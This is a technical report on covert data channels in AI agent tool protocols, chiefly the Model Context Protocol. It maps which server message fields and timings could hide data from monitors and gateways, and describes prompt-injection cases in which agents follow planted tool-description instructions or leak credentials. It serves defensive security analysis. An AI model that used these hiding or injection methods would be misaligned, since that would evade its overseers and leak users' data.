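# Covert data channels in AI agent tool protocols

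## The messages that tool servers send to AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling outside tools, for example to search files, query a database or file a ticket. A tool protocol is the common set of rules by which agents find and call these tools. The agent's software sends a request, and the server, which is the program behind the tool, sends back results, progress reports, error messages and notices that something has changed. Each message has an official purpose, but most also leave room for content or timing choices that the purpose doesn't need. That room could serve as a covert channel, a path that passes information in breach of a security policy by means not intended for passing it. How serious this is depends first on what a server can send, at whose request, and who reads it.

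The most important protocol here is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 and handed to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, explains that connecting n AI models to m data sources one pair at a time takes up to n × m pieces of software, while a common protocol ideally takes only n + m. The article also cites a Linux Foundation count of more than 10,000 published servers by December 2025. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries for building MCP programs, nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

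### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and enforces any security policy. Inside the host, each client uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server, so a host with three servers runs three clients. The server is the program that offers tools or data, either on the same machine or on the internet. One of the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

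That separation holds between connections, but the model is on the host's side of all of them. *What Is an MCP Server* (Mikelionis, 2026), a guide from the web-data company Decodo, points out that the model can copy details of the conversation into a tool's arguments and carry data from one server's result into a call to another server.

### One search, message by message

Take an employee who asks an agent for the company's travel policy. The host has access to a server for the company's document store, and its client has already asked that server for a list of tools. The list came back with a name, a description and an input format for each tool. The model reads the descriptions and picks one, here `search_documents`. The host may stop to ask the employee for approval. Then the client sends a request:

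```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_documents",
    "arguments": { "query": "travel policy" },
    "_meta": {
      "progressToken": "search-7",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a light convention for calling a procedure in another program by sending it structured text. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `_meta` block holds information about the message itself. MCP's *Overview* requires this block in every request to include the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports (none, in this case). The client asks for progress reports by including a progress token.

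The store is large, so the server reports partway through:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/progress",
  "params": {
    "progressToken": "search-7",
    "progress": 400,
    "total": 1200,
    "message": "Searching the 2026 folder"
  }
}
```

A progress report is a notification, a one-way message that has no `id` and that the receiver must not answer. Under the Model Context Protocol, its token must belong to an active request, its progress number must increase with each report, and the reports must stop when the work ends. The server decides whether to report at all, how often, whether to include a total, and what to write in the `message` field.

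When the search finishes, the server sends the result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "1 match: Travel policy, revised March 2026" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The client passes this to the host, which normally adds the text to what the model reads before it writes an answer. It is less certain what the host does with the progress line. The line should be human-readable, but the Model Context Protocol lets each application decide how to use its model and what to give it. One host may show the line beside a spinner, and another may only write it to a file.

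### The other kinds of server message

Besides the results of tool calls, a server returns file contents, reusable prompt templates and the list of tools. The protocol lets a result take any JSON structure. The tool list deserves attention because the model treats the wording of a tool's description as instructions, as Mikelionis notes. When a request fails, the server returns an error instead of a result. An error has an integer code, a message explaining what went wrong and, optionally, further data of any type, so it can hold nearly as much as a result.

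Servers send log messages so that developers and operators can see what the server is doing. Each message has one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency", an optional name for the part of the program that wrote it, and any data the server attaches. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids servers from including credentials, personal information or internal details that could help an attacker. It leaves the checking to whoever builds the software and advises them to limit the rate of messages and watch for sensitive content.

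Servers send change notices so that clients don't have to keep asking whether anything is new. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) has one notice each for changes to the list of tools, the list of prompts and the list of resources. A fourth is for updates to a particular resource, which is a piece of data that the server offers for reading, such as a file. These messages are nearly empty. If someone edits a travel policy, for example, the notice gives the file's address, and the client has to request the new text. Apart from the address, the notice conveys only that something happened at a certain moment, and the server decides when to send it.

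*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes three kinds of requests for input that servers can send to clients. Elicitation puts a question to the user, sampling requests a completion from the client's model, and a roots request retrieves the list of folders the client exposes. Of all the server messages, these bear most directly on data leaving a session, because the reply goes to the server by design. A server could obtain data this way without any hidden encoding, by sending a plausible question that a trusting user answers.

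### Two transports

A local server normally uses standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives to a running program. The client starts the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its input, one per line, and reads all messages from its output. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), a server may write three kinds of message to that output: responses, notifications about a request still in progress, and change notices for a subscription. It may also write free text to a separate error stream for logging, and the client may capture that text, forward it or ignore it. The rules on message format don't apply to the error stream, so a monitor that reads only protocol messages will miss this text.

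A remote server typically uses Streamable HTTP. The client sends each message as a separate HTTP POST to a single web address, and the server replies with either one JSON object or a stream of server-sent events, a web standard for delivering a series of messages over one open response. In the search above, the server would need the stream because a single JSON reply cannot deliver a progress report before the result.

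Two small provisions in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) affect monitoring. When a server opens a stream, it should attach a header that tells proxies such as nginx not to buffer events, so the client receives each event soon after the server sends it, with the server's timing largely intact. The maintainers also encourage servers to keep long-lived streams from timing out by sending an occasional comment line, which the client must ignore. Like a local server's error stream, these lines are server output that never appears as an MCP message.

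### What changed between November 2025 and July 2026

The list of messages has hardly changed since 2025. The July 2026 revision mostly changed the occasions on which a server may send them. MCP began with a single desktop application talking to a server process on the same machine, as the Agentic AI Foundation recounts, and a lasting two-way connection suits that arrangement well. It suits a large web service badly, because an operator who runs many copies of a server has to steer each client back to the copy that remembers it, or give all the copies a shared memory. The revision of 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol (2026) called the largest since launch, did away with the lasting connection. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol and, for the older HTTP rules, the Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) give these main differences:

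| | Revision of 25 November 2025 | Revision of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | An opening handshake; over HTTP the server may assign a session ID, which the client then repeats | No handshake and no protocol session; each request carries its own version and capabilities |
| Messages unrelated to a current request | The client may open a standing HTTP stream, on which the server can send requests and notifications | Change notices only, on a stream that the client opens for them |
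| Log messages | The client sets a level that applies to later messages | Only for a request that names a log level, and only on that request's own stream |
| Change notices | The client subscribes to individual resources; other notices can arrive on the standing stream | Only the types that the client lists when it subscribes |
| Requests for input | The server sends a request of its own and waits | The server returns an "input required" result, and the client retries with the answer |
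| Broken HTTP stream | The client may resume it, and the server may replay missed messages | The request is lost, and the client must issue it again as a new one |

Progress reports changed the least. The Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2025) allowed either side to send them. Now only the server sends them, and their fields are unchanged.

The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* changes how a server asks for input. Suppose the document store has a current archive and an old one, the server needs to know which to search, and the client has declared that it can put questions to the user. Under the 2025 rules, the server would send the client a request and keep the search open while it waited. Under the new rules, the server answers the search at once with a result of the type `input_required`, which contains the question. The client asks the user, then sends the original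 search again with the answer attached and a new `id`. The server can also include a string called the request state in its result, which lets it continue the search without having stored anything. The client must return this string unchanged and must not inspect it.

The host keeps some control over these requests. A server may request only the kinds of input that the client has declared in its capabilities, and it may not receive an answer. The travel-policy request above listed no capabilities, so the server could not request any of the three kinds.

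The revision makes it easier to monitor traffic for messages that break the rules. Under the revised specification, nearly every server message belongs to a request or subscription that the client started, and software can detect a violation when a message belongs to neither. The revision does far less to limit content, because a server that follows every rule still controls the wording of its results and the number of progress reports it sends. The prohibitions also work only if server developers follow them. A host that never asked for log messages is guaranteed not to receive any only if its client discards those that arrive anyway.

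### Deprecated features that still work

The maintainers also deprecated Roots, Sampling and Logging. A deprecated feature stays in the specification, and existing software can keep using it, but new software shouldn't adopt it. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* gives the earliest removal of all three as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, though the maintainers may wait longer. Elicitation isn't deprecated, so servers can still use it to ask users questions.

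The suggested replacements mostly send the same information by another route. Developers should pass folders as tool arguments or settings instead of using Roots, and call a model provider directly instead of using Sampling. For logging, they should use a local server's error stream or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and performance data. Ending protocol logging removes one channel, but a log line that used to arrive as an MCP message in a known format may now arrive as free text on a stream that the client is free to ignore.

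In the Model Context Protocol, old-style sampling and roots requests work only on connections that follow the old rules. Server code that sends them on a new connection fails because no channel exists to carry a request from server to client; the protocol's Python SDK documentation shows the resulting error. Under the new revision, servers can use both features only inside an "input required" result.

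### Why older behaviour persists

Such connections are still common. In the November 2026 edition of the Decodo guide, Mikelionis reports a test of about 1,500 remote servers, one in every 22 of those in the official registry. Of the 495 that answered without a sign-in, 127 (about 26%) were on the July 2026 revision, and most used the older handshake. The count excludes local servers and servers that require a login, so the share across all deployments could be quite different. Decodo is a vendor and made the count itself, but it has no obvious reason to skew it.

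The maintainers planned for old and new versions of the Model Context Protocol to overlap. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, clients and servers may support several versions at once, and the four main SDKs kept backward compatibility, so most server authors don't have to change anything to stay connected. GitHub moved its server to the new design before the official release and kept older clients working. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support across the Claude products as still coming.

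Older connections keep older defaults. In the official PHP library, for example, the default log level for older clients is "warning", according to the Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, so the server sends warnings and anything more serious even if the client never set a level. A client on the new revision that names no level gets no log messages. The library also still accepts old-style subscriptions to a resource, but it doesn't automatically send those clients change notices, and over HTTP a queued notice waits for the client's next request, as the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* explains.

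Version negotiation creates a less obvious problem, because the server's behaviour determines which rules apply. The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) uses the term "dual-era" for software that supports both the old rules and the new. A dual-era client tries the new rules first and falls back to the old handshake if it doesn't recognise the server's reply as a new one. On a local connection, the TypeScript library also treats a server that doesn't answer in time as an old one, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. A dishonest server could therefore pose as an old one to get the looser rules back, though this is an inference from the fallback procedure, not a reported attack. A host can prevent this by refusing to fall back, but it would then lose access to about three in four of the open servers in Decodo's sample.

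### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents, whereas MCP connects them to tools. A2A can send updates on a long task by streaming or by push notification, and only streaming closely resembles MCP's method. Under the A2A specification, streaming sends status changes as server-sent events, much as MCP sends progress reports, but it can also send the output itself in instalments. For push notifications, the client registers a web address and may then disconnect, and the server sends HTTP POST requests to that address as the task progresses; Svix describes the same arrangement in a glossary entry on A2A 1.0. The core of MCP has no equivalent, because an MCP server can write only to a connection that the client has opened and still holds open. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* shows that an A2A agent declares in advance whether it supports streaming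 and push notifications, so a defender can find out which to expect. A gateway that reads only the replies to outgoing requests would miss push notifications.

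## What makes a server message a covert channel

Whether a server's choices of wording, numbers and timing can count as a covert channel depends on the definition. Security researchers have used two main definitions, one based on the intended purpose of a communication path and the other on what the rules forbid.

### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson introduced the idea in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) with the example of a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Even if the customer stops the service from opening any other files, it can still do its job badly, which leaves the wrong output as evidence, or pass the data to the program's owner, which usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from sending information to any program except the one that called it.

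Lampson lists seven ways a service can leak data to its owner. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner looks for, or send a message to the owner's program. It can encode data in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It can open and close a file that another program is trying to use, which turns the system's file locks into a signal. Finally, it can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running at the same time can measure the effect. That last signal is noisy, but with a suitable code, any nonzero effect is enough to send the data reliably.

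Most of the seven routes Lampson lists use storage that the operating system maintains and other programs can read. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel because it exists to carry information and the service only adds more information to it. Lampson uses "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", and the load on the machine is the only one of the seven that fits this definition.

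The proposed remedy first requires a confined service to keep no memory between calls. The caller then determines what the service may put into the remaining channels. For instance, the caller can calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system can hold the service to an agreed load, slowing it down if necessary. Lampson expected this to take a lot of resources. A less demanding option is to tolerate some leakage and limit the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry.

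A local tool server fits Lampson's confinement model well, because the host is the customer and the server is a service running on the host's own machine. A remote server fits badly. It runs on its owner's machine, so the owner already has whatever the client sends, and there is nothing left to confine. In both cases, Lampson's rule lets a service return anything to its caller, which here is the client, so a server message doesn't leak anything just by reaching the client. It leaks if someone else, such as whoever collects the host's logs, can read it or see it arrive.

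### Definition by breach of policy

The US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983, define a covert channel differently, as one that lets a process transfer information "in a manner that violates the system's security policy" (quoted in Gligor, 1993, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*). Under this definition, a channel is covert if the policy forbids the flow, regardless of what the designer intended.

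Each definition counts some channels as covert that the other does not. Data hidden in a bill travels by a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, but the channel is covert under the government criteria if policy forbids the owner to have the data. The same is true of data hidden in the wording of a log message, because logs exist to carry information. If a server's progress reports slow down when it is busy, an attentive client learns something about its load by a path that nobody designed for the purpose. This channel is covert in Lampson's terms, much like his example of the loaded machine, but not under the government criteria unless a policy makes the load secret.

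Gligor argues that the concept of a covert channel is meaningless in a system where programs may release a user's data at their own discretion, because a malicious program could release the data openly. The concept applies only where the system imposes rules on information flow that individual programs can't waive. An agent host may ask the user to approve tool calls and still have no rule about which server's data may reach which other server. Under a strict reading of the policy definition, such a host has no covert channels, but that doesn't make it safer. Its operator has to specify which flows are forbidden before anyone can look for covert channels.

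The current US government definition, in the glossary entry *covert channel* from the standards agency NIST, draws on both traditions. The channel must be "unintended or unauthorized", violate the security policy, and connect "two cooperating entities" without exceeding either entity's access permissions. Server messages fit this last condition because a server has permission to write log lines, a log collector has permission to read them, and every access check passes.

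The NIST entry also restricts covert channels to paths within one system, which is hard to apply to a remote server. Network researchers have long ignored that limit. *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (Wendzel, Zander and colleagues, 2014) describes how the field's attention moved from single computers to networks in the 1990s. Researchers then came to think of covert channels more broadly, as ways to hide that any communication is taking place and not only as ways to break a policy.

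For tool servers, it makes sense to use the term "covert channel" only when information flows against policy and through a means not intended to carry it. The policy condition keeps the term from covering every irregular delay, and the condition about means keeps it from covering every leak, such as a server emailing a customer list to a competitor.

### Storage channels and timing channels

A storage channel hides information in something that one party writes and another reads, such as the content of a message. A timing channel hides it in when or how often something happens. NIST defines a *covert timing channel* more narrowly, as one in which one party varies its use of a system resource and the other notices the effect on response times. In this later usage, storage channels are a kind of covert channel, whereas Lampson treated them as a separate group.

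A storage channel doesn't need a text field. Gligor gives an example from Unix, an operating system that refuses to delete a directory with files in it. Suppose a program with access to secrets can add a file to a directory or remove one, and a program without that access tries to delete the directory. Whether the deletion succeeds reveals to the second program what the first one did. The error message is accurate, and the system is working as its designers intended. Millen (1987) notes more generally that messages denying access are themselves a source of information. The same is true of tool servers, where a failed call reveals something even if nobody reads the error text.

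Gligor describes a timing channel between two programs that take turns on one processor. The sender varies how much of each turn it uses, and the receiver measures how long it has to wait.

Gligor sees no fundamental difference in theory between storage and timing channels. Any sender and receiver have to synchronize. If they use a clock, the channel is a timing channel, and if they replace the clock with a shared variable, it becomes a storage channel. A timestamped log line blurs the distinction in a similar way, because the time the server writes into the message is part of its content.

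The difference between storage and timing channels still matters in practice. Storage channels have almost no noise because networks deliver message content intact, as Wendzel and colleagues explain. These channels are easy to use, but most are also easy to detect and remove. Network conditions always disturb timing, which makes timing channels harder to use but also harder to detect and remove.

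### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a situation closer to a monitored tool server. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape but can communicate only through the warden, who agrees to carry their letters if the contents are completely open to inspection. The prisoners have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent to someone who reads every word. Simmons called the hidden path a subliminal channel. In an example from Wendzel and colleagues, the prisoners vary the spacing between the lines of a letter.

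The confinement problem is how to stop a program from communicating with outsiders at all. In Simmons's prisoners' problem, the prisoners are allowed to write to each other, just as a server is allowed to send results and progress reports. Like the warden, a gateway between client and server can inspect each message in full and still miss information hidden in it for a recipient who knows how to find it.

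Researchers distinguish between passive and active wardens. A passive warden reads messages and tries to detect hidden communication. An active warden can also change messages, hold them back or insert false ones. A gateway that only logs messages is a passive warden, while one that rewrites or delays them is active.

### Open exfiltration, side channels and prompt injection

When a model puts a password into the arguments of a tool call, this is open exfiltration, because the password leaves in readable form through a field meant to carry data. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a scenario in which a malicious file in a code repository contains instructions for an agent to read the user's cloud credentials and post them in a public GitHub issue. The damage could be severe, but the credentials can be read without decoding.

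Covert channels matter less when data can leave by an open route. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that in classified systems, a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need a covert channel to compromise secret data. Similarly, a remote server that receives a customer list in its normal work can copy the list directly to its owner, and has no reason to hide it in progress reports. Covert channels become attractive where a defender has closed or begun to watch the easier routes, most obviously in a sandboxed local server with no network access of its own.

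A side channel has no willing sender. For example, someone watching encrypted traffic might use the size of a server's reply to guess which document it contains, though neither the server nor the client wants to reveal it. This is not a covert channel because it does not meet NIST's condition that two entities cooperate.

In prompt injection, which runs in the opposite direction, an attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry group's guide, attributes the problem to language models' lack of a firm boundary between data and instructions. Injection changes what an agent does, while a covert channel carries data, but one attack can involve both. In the GitHub scenario, the text in the malicious file is the injection, and the data leaves through a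 public issue, which is an open channel rather than a covert one.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a server writes a user's password in plain text into a log line that nobody reads. This breaks MCP's rule against credentials in log messages. But log messages exist to carry text, and the password is not encoded, so anyone who opens the file can see it. It has gone unnoticed only because nobody has looked, and nothing has passed between two parties while the line remains unread. This is best called an exposure. If the server's owner later collects the log, the exposure becomes a leak of the kind Lampson illustrates with a service that writes a file for its owner to pick up. This is also the easiest of the three cases for a defender, because a program that searches for passwords has a good chance of finding the password.

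A progress bar whose pauses depend on a secret is harder to classify, because the classification depends on why the pauses are there. If the server's author chose them so that an accomplice watching the bar could recover the secret, and the policy forbids this, they form a covert timing channel. If an honest server pauses because it has more files to search for some users than for others, an observer could learn the same secret from the same pauses, but that would be a side channel. The two servers could send identical messages at identical times, so no monitor could tell them apart from the traffic alone. Evening out the pauses defends against both, and doesn't require anyone to determine the author's intentions.

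If a client asks for one customer's record and the server returns fifty, the extra records are not in themselves a covert channel. They violate the access policy if the user has no right to see them and are wasteful otherwise, but the server sends them openly, in a result meant to deliver records. They could become a covert channel if the server selected or arranged them to convey something besides their contents, such as a fact about a different customer. If the user had the right to see every record, an inspector who checked access rights would find nothing wrong.

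### Where server messages leave room

The same reasoning applies to each field. The rules in the table below come from the 2026 MCP specification and the changelog for its July revision. The entries in the second column are inferences from the message formats, not reports of attacks.

| Part of the message | What the server can vary | Kind of channel | Rules that narrow the room |
|---|---|---|---|
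| Text and JSON in results, logs and errors | Wording, spacing, order of fields, extra data, severity level, error code | Storage | No log messages unless the request names a log level; no credentials in logs; only part of the range of server error codes is free for developers to define |
| Numbers in progress reports | Size of each step, the total, the number of reports | Storage for the values, timing for the number of reports | Progress must increase with each report, and the token must belong to an active request |
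| Handles | The whole string | Storage | None on the content |
| Request state | The whole string | Storage | None on the content; the client must return it unchanged and must not inspect it |
| Metadata | The server's description of itself, trace data, how long a result stays fresh | Storage | Some fields have a fixed set of values |
| Order of listed tools | The sequence | Storage | The order should be deterministic, and the list no longer varies by connection |
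| Change notices | Whether and when to send one; for a resource, which address | Timing, plus storage for the address | Only the types that the client requested, on a stream that the client opened |

Free text and arbitrary JSON leave the most room for hidden data. A server can phrase "no documents found" in many ways, and the reader's task rarely depends on which one it picks. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol widened this room slightly by allowing the structured part of a tool's result to be any JSON value, according to the protocol's changelog. The revision also divided the range of server error codes, leaving 20 for developers to define and reserving 80 for the specification. This division does not restrict the text or data that accompany the codes.

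The rule on progress values limits a server's choice of numbers only slightly. It prevents the values from decreasing, but a server can still go from 400 to either 450 or 460, and a client can't check which is correct without a measure of the remaining work.

Handles and request state are opaque, meaning only the server has to be able to interpret them. A handle is a string the server issues to refer to something it will need to find again, such as an open document. The Model Context Protocol introduced handles to replace sessions, and the agent passes them back as ordinary tool arguments. An official extension for long-running tasks also lets servers return task handles that the client hasn't asked for. Request state comes back with the user's answer and also has legitimate uses. For example, a server can put its own identifier there to match the answer to the original question.

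Random-looking strings are normal in both fields, so a monitor can't identify hidden data by a string's odd appearance. The fields also undermine Lampson's rule about memory. Even if an operator wipes a server's storage after each call, the server can get information back from earlier calls because the client kept it and returned it. For request state, the client is also required not to inspect the string, which makes hidden data harder to detect. This follows from the design and is not evidence of abuse, but an operator who relies on a server being stateless should take it into account.

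Metadata is easy to overlook because neither the user nor the model needs most of it. Under the July 2026 rules, servers should identify themselves in the metadata of every result. The changelog also documents metadata keys for trace context, the identifiers that monitoring software uses to follow a request between programs. Results that list tools, prompts or resources, or that return a resource's contents, must now include a freshness hint in milliseconds, which tells the client how long it may reuse them. This hint sits beside the main content rather than in the metadata block, but it also leaves room for hidden data, since few people would notice whether a list of tools stays fresh for 60,000 milliseconds or 60,007. The neighbouring field, which controls whether shared caches may store the result, leaves less room because its only values are "public" and "private".

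The order of a tool list could carry hidden data, since ten tools can appear in more than three million orders. The revision reduces this risk by saying that servers should return tools in a deterministic order, and the list no longer varies from one connection to another. The stated reason for the fixed order is caching, which lets clients reuse the list and model providers reuse work already done on an unchanged prompt. Any security benefit is a side effect, and it is limited because the rule is only a recommendation and allows any order that is consistent. Even so, a client that stores the list can notice if the order changes while the tools stay the same.

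A server can convey information through whether and when it sends a change notice, and inspecting the notice's content won't reveal that information. When a notice concerns the tool list, the client can check whether the list changed. This would expose a server that sends false notices, but not one that times real changes to convey information.

The survey by Wendzel and colleagues gives some reason to think that hiding data in server messages is not new in kind. They examined 109 techniques for hiding data in network protocols, published between 1987 and 2013, and grouped them into 11 patterns, four of which cover almost 70% of the techniques. They also argue that a pattern found in one protocol can carry over to another. The survey concentrates on fields that machines interpret, so it is a better guide to the numbers, metadata and timing of server messages than to their prose. It also predates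 MCP by a decade, so applying it to MCP is an inference.

Wendzel and colleagues add that a sender can use several patterns at once to move more data, or switch between them if one stops working. If a defender keeps the tool order constant but ignores the freshness hint, the sender may switch to the hint.

Changes to the specification could close some of the channels in the table. For example, the maintainers could require servers to list tools alphabetically or to round the freshness hint to the nearest minute. Gligor similarly distinguishes channels that a change of specification would remove from fundamental ones, which exist under any specification as long as programs share hardware. Timing looks fundamental because a server decides when its work is finished, whatever the message format.

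### How the threat taxonomies class exfiltration

Two taxonomies published in early 2026 try to cover the threats to MCP systematically. Shen and colleagues list 38 threats. Data theft is number 24, "Data Exfiltration via Tool Output", which they class as information disclosure and group with resource abuse. They describe agents that return, log or forward sensitive data during seemingly normal work. Most of their examples are open exfiltration, such as reading a file and emailing its contents. Some are closer to covert channels, such as data in logs that an attacker reads later, or data encoded in web addresses and domain name lookups.

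The Coalition for Secure AI's guide also lists data exfiltration as number 24, under inadequate data protection and confidentiality controls. It treats the threat as conventional, meaning that it applies broadly and doesn't arise from MCP's design. The guide mentions leakage through logging, error messages and debug output. It uses the phrase "covert data exfiltration" once, about unauthorised servers that an organisation doesn't know it has, not about information hidden in an approved server's messages.

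Neither taxonomy lists server notifications as a data channel. When Shen and colleagues mention notifications, they mean approval requests that wear down the user's attention. Their method may explain the omission. They started with a broad list of theoretical threats and kept only those that had been shown to work, in a laboratory or in the field. They would have excluded a hidden channel in progress reports if nobody had published one, even if it was feasible. The omission is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous such a channel is, though it does suggest that they knew of no documented case by March 2026.

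A covert channel in a notification would still fit under exfiltration in both lists, since they sort threats by harm or by type of remedy, but the remedies fit less well. Shen and colleagues recommend marking sensitive data when a tool reads it, then blocking it from reaching any tool that can send it over the network. This is a sensible defence against the GitHub scenario, but it would not catch a server that already holds the data and encodes it in the size of its progress steps, because the marked data never appears in a tool call.

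## How hidden data could leave a session

A session is one user's run of a host with its connected servers and the data they share. Data hidden in a server message is still inside the session when it reaches the client. It leaves only if an outsider can read the message there or a second step passes the data on. Anyone who wants to use server messages as a covert channel must find one of these ways out before deciding where in a message to hide the data.

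### Four premises

The claim that a particular message could leak data covertly rests on four premises:

- The sender has the secret.
- The sender can vary the message without spoiling its ordinary purpose.
- A receiver who shouldn't have the secret can observe the variation.
- A policy forbids the transfer.

If the sender lacks the secret or the receiver can't see the variation, nothing leaks. If no policy forbids the transfer, data may still leak, but not through a covert channel in the sense defined above. The sender could be the whole server, one compromised library inside an otherwise honest program, another customer's agent, or the host's own model.

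The premise about variation is the easiest to grant. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, admits that its controls can't fully remove four kinds of channel: the interval between calls, the length of an output, the choice of whether to make a call at all, and the choice between several legitimate phrasings or orderings. The design is about what agents send out, but a server has much the same choices when it replies. The other premises depend on who runs the client, who else can see the messages and what the operator has forbidden, so they need checking against particular arrangements:

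| Arrangement | Likely sender | Receiver | What takes the data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's server answers a client that an outsider runs | Hostile code inside the server | The outsider | The reply itself |
| Several customers share one server | Another customer's hijacked agent | A customer | Something the customers share, such as the server's load |
| The host copies messages to a log store | A local server with no network access | Anyone who can read the store | The copying |
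| The model uses one server's text in a call to another server | The server that supplied the text | The second server | The model |
| A server requests input | The user or the host's model | The server that asked | The answer |

The covert use of all five channels is inferred from how MCP works. Researchers have demonstrated data leaking openly through some of them, mostly from client to server.

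### A client that an outsider runs

Suppose a retailer runs a server that lets customers' agents check on orders. The server can read the order database, and people outside the retailer run the clients that connect to it. An attacker who got hostile code into the server, perhaps through a software library it uses, could connect as an ordinary customer and recover data hidden in ordinary replies. The attacker's client sees every field and can time every message. The transfer clearly breaks the retailer's policy, and the data reaches the attacker directly, without a second step.

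The hostile code could also add other customers' records to a reply without disguising them. But a retailer that scans outgoing replies for names and addresses would probably catch that, so an attacker has a reason to hide the data.

The weakest assumption here is that the sender has the secret, because the retailer can limit what the sender can read. If the server reads the database with only the calling customer's permissions, hostile code can reach little beyond that customer's records. The code might still find other people's data in memory if one process serves many customers at once.

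### Several customers on one server

The Coalition for Secure AI lists weak isolation between customers as a separate threat, with shared memory, sessions and credentials as examples. It cites a May 2025 incident at the software company Asana, in which a flaw in this isolation mixed data across organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. The exposure was accidental and not hidden, but it shows that a shared service can leak data by giving it to the wrong customers. Most of the demonstrations below instead rely on an agent sending data to a server.

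In a covert version, the sender is more likely to be one customer's hijacked agent than the server's owner, who already has every customer's data. If an attacker hijacked an agent through prompt injection and the agent had no permitted way to contact them, it could signal by making the shared server busier or less busy. The attacker, as another customer, could watch for the effect on the pace of their own progress reports. This works like Lampson's loaded machine, even though the server is honest and all its messages are accurate.

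The channel is weakest at the receiving end, because every other customer's activity adds noise to what the receiver observes. The July 2026 revision may make receiving even harder. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), any request can now go to any running copy of a server, so two customers often won't be using the same machine, though they may still share a database behind it.

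Other parts of the revision block some leaks but can allow others. Because the Model Context Protocol (2026) confines log messages to the stream of the request that asked for them, a compliant server can't send one customer's log lines to another. The uniform tool list makes it harder to show an accomplice a special list, but if one customer's actions can change the uniform list, every customer can see the change. If a server wrongly marks a private result as "public", shared caches could pass it to other customers, which would again be an open leak.

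### Messages copied to a log store

A local server in a sandbox with no network connection can send data only to its client. But if the host records the server's messages and forwards them to a central store, that data can reach everyone who reads the store. For example, suppose a contractor maintains a server that searches confidential contracts, and is allowed to read its diagnostic logs but not the contracts. If the contractor has altered the server to hide contract details in its log lines, they can read those details in the central store without connecting to the server.

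The most doubtful assumption is that the receiver can observe the variation. The operator decides who may read the store and which parts of a message the host records, and a contractor who sees only a count of errors learns very little. But developers can set up the copying without thinking of it as releasing data. An example in the Model Context Protocol's C# documentation writes incoming log messages to the console, and many organisations collect console output automatically.

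There is good evidence that secrets end up in such places by accident. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 10,655 MCP servers in five programming languages. Without running the servers, their software traced whether a sensitive value could reach a result, an error, a log or an outbound connection. They found private information in 6,657 servers and a feasible leak in 1,317, or 12.4% of the total. Credentials made up 56% of the sensitive items. In some of the servers they examined closely, login tokens were written to logs, and anyone with access to those logs could have reused them.

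Yan and colleagues counted feasible paths through code, so the 12.4% isn't a rate of actual leaks. The potential leaks also involved plain text that developers had failed to remove, and the rules for logs matched print and logging statements in general, not MCP log notifications specifically. The 62.5% of servers that contained private information may be more relevant to covert channels, because it suggests that the first premise, that the sender has something worth hiding, often holds.

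### The model as a relay between servers

Under the Model Context Protocol, the host controls interactions between servers. But the model works with all of them, so any server that can influence the model may be able to obtain another server's data.

*Jumping the line*, a post from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that a malicious server can use the model to relay messages to servers it has no direct connection to. The researchers put instructions in a tool's description, which the model receives as soon as the client fetches the tool list, before anyone has called the tool. The clients and models they tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instructions when using other tools and added a harmful step to the user's commands. This experiment was narrower than the argument, because only instructions moved from the server to the model, and they weren't hidden. The post says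 the same method could be used to steal source code but doesn't report testing this.

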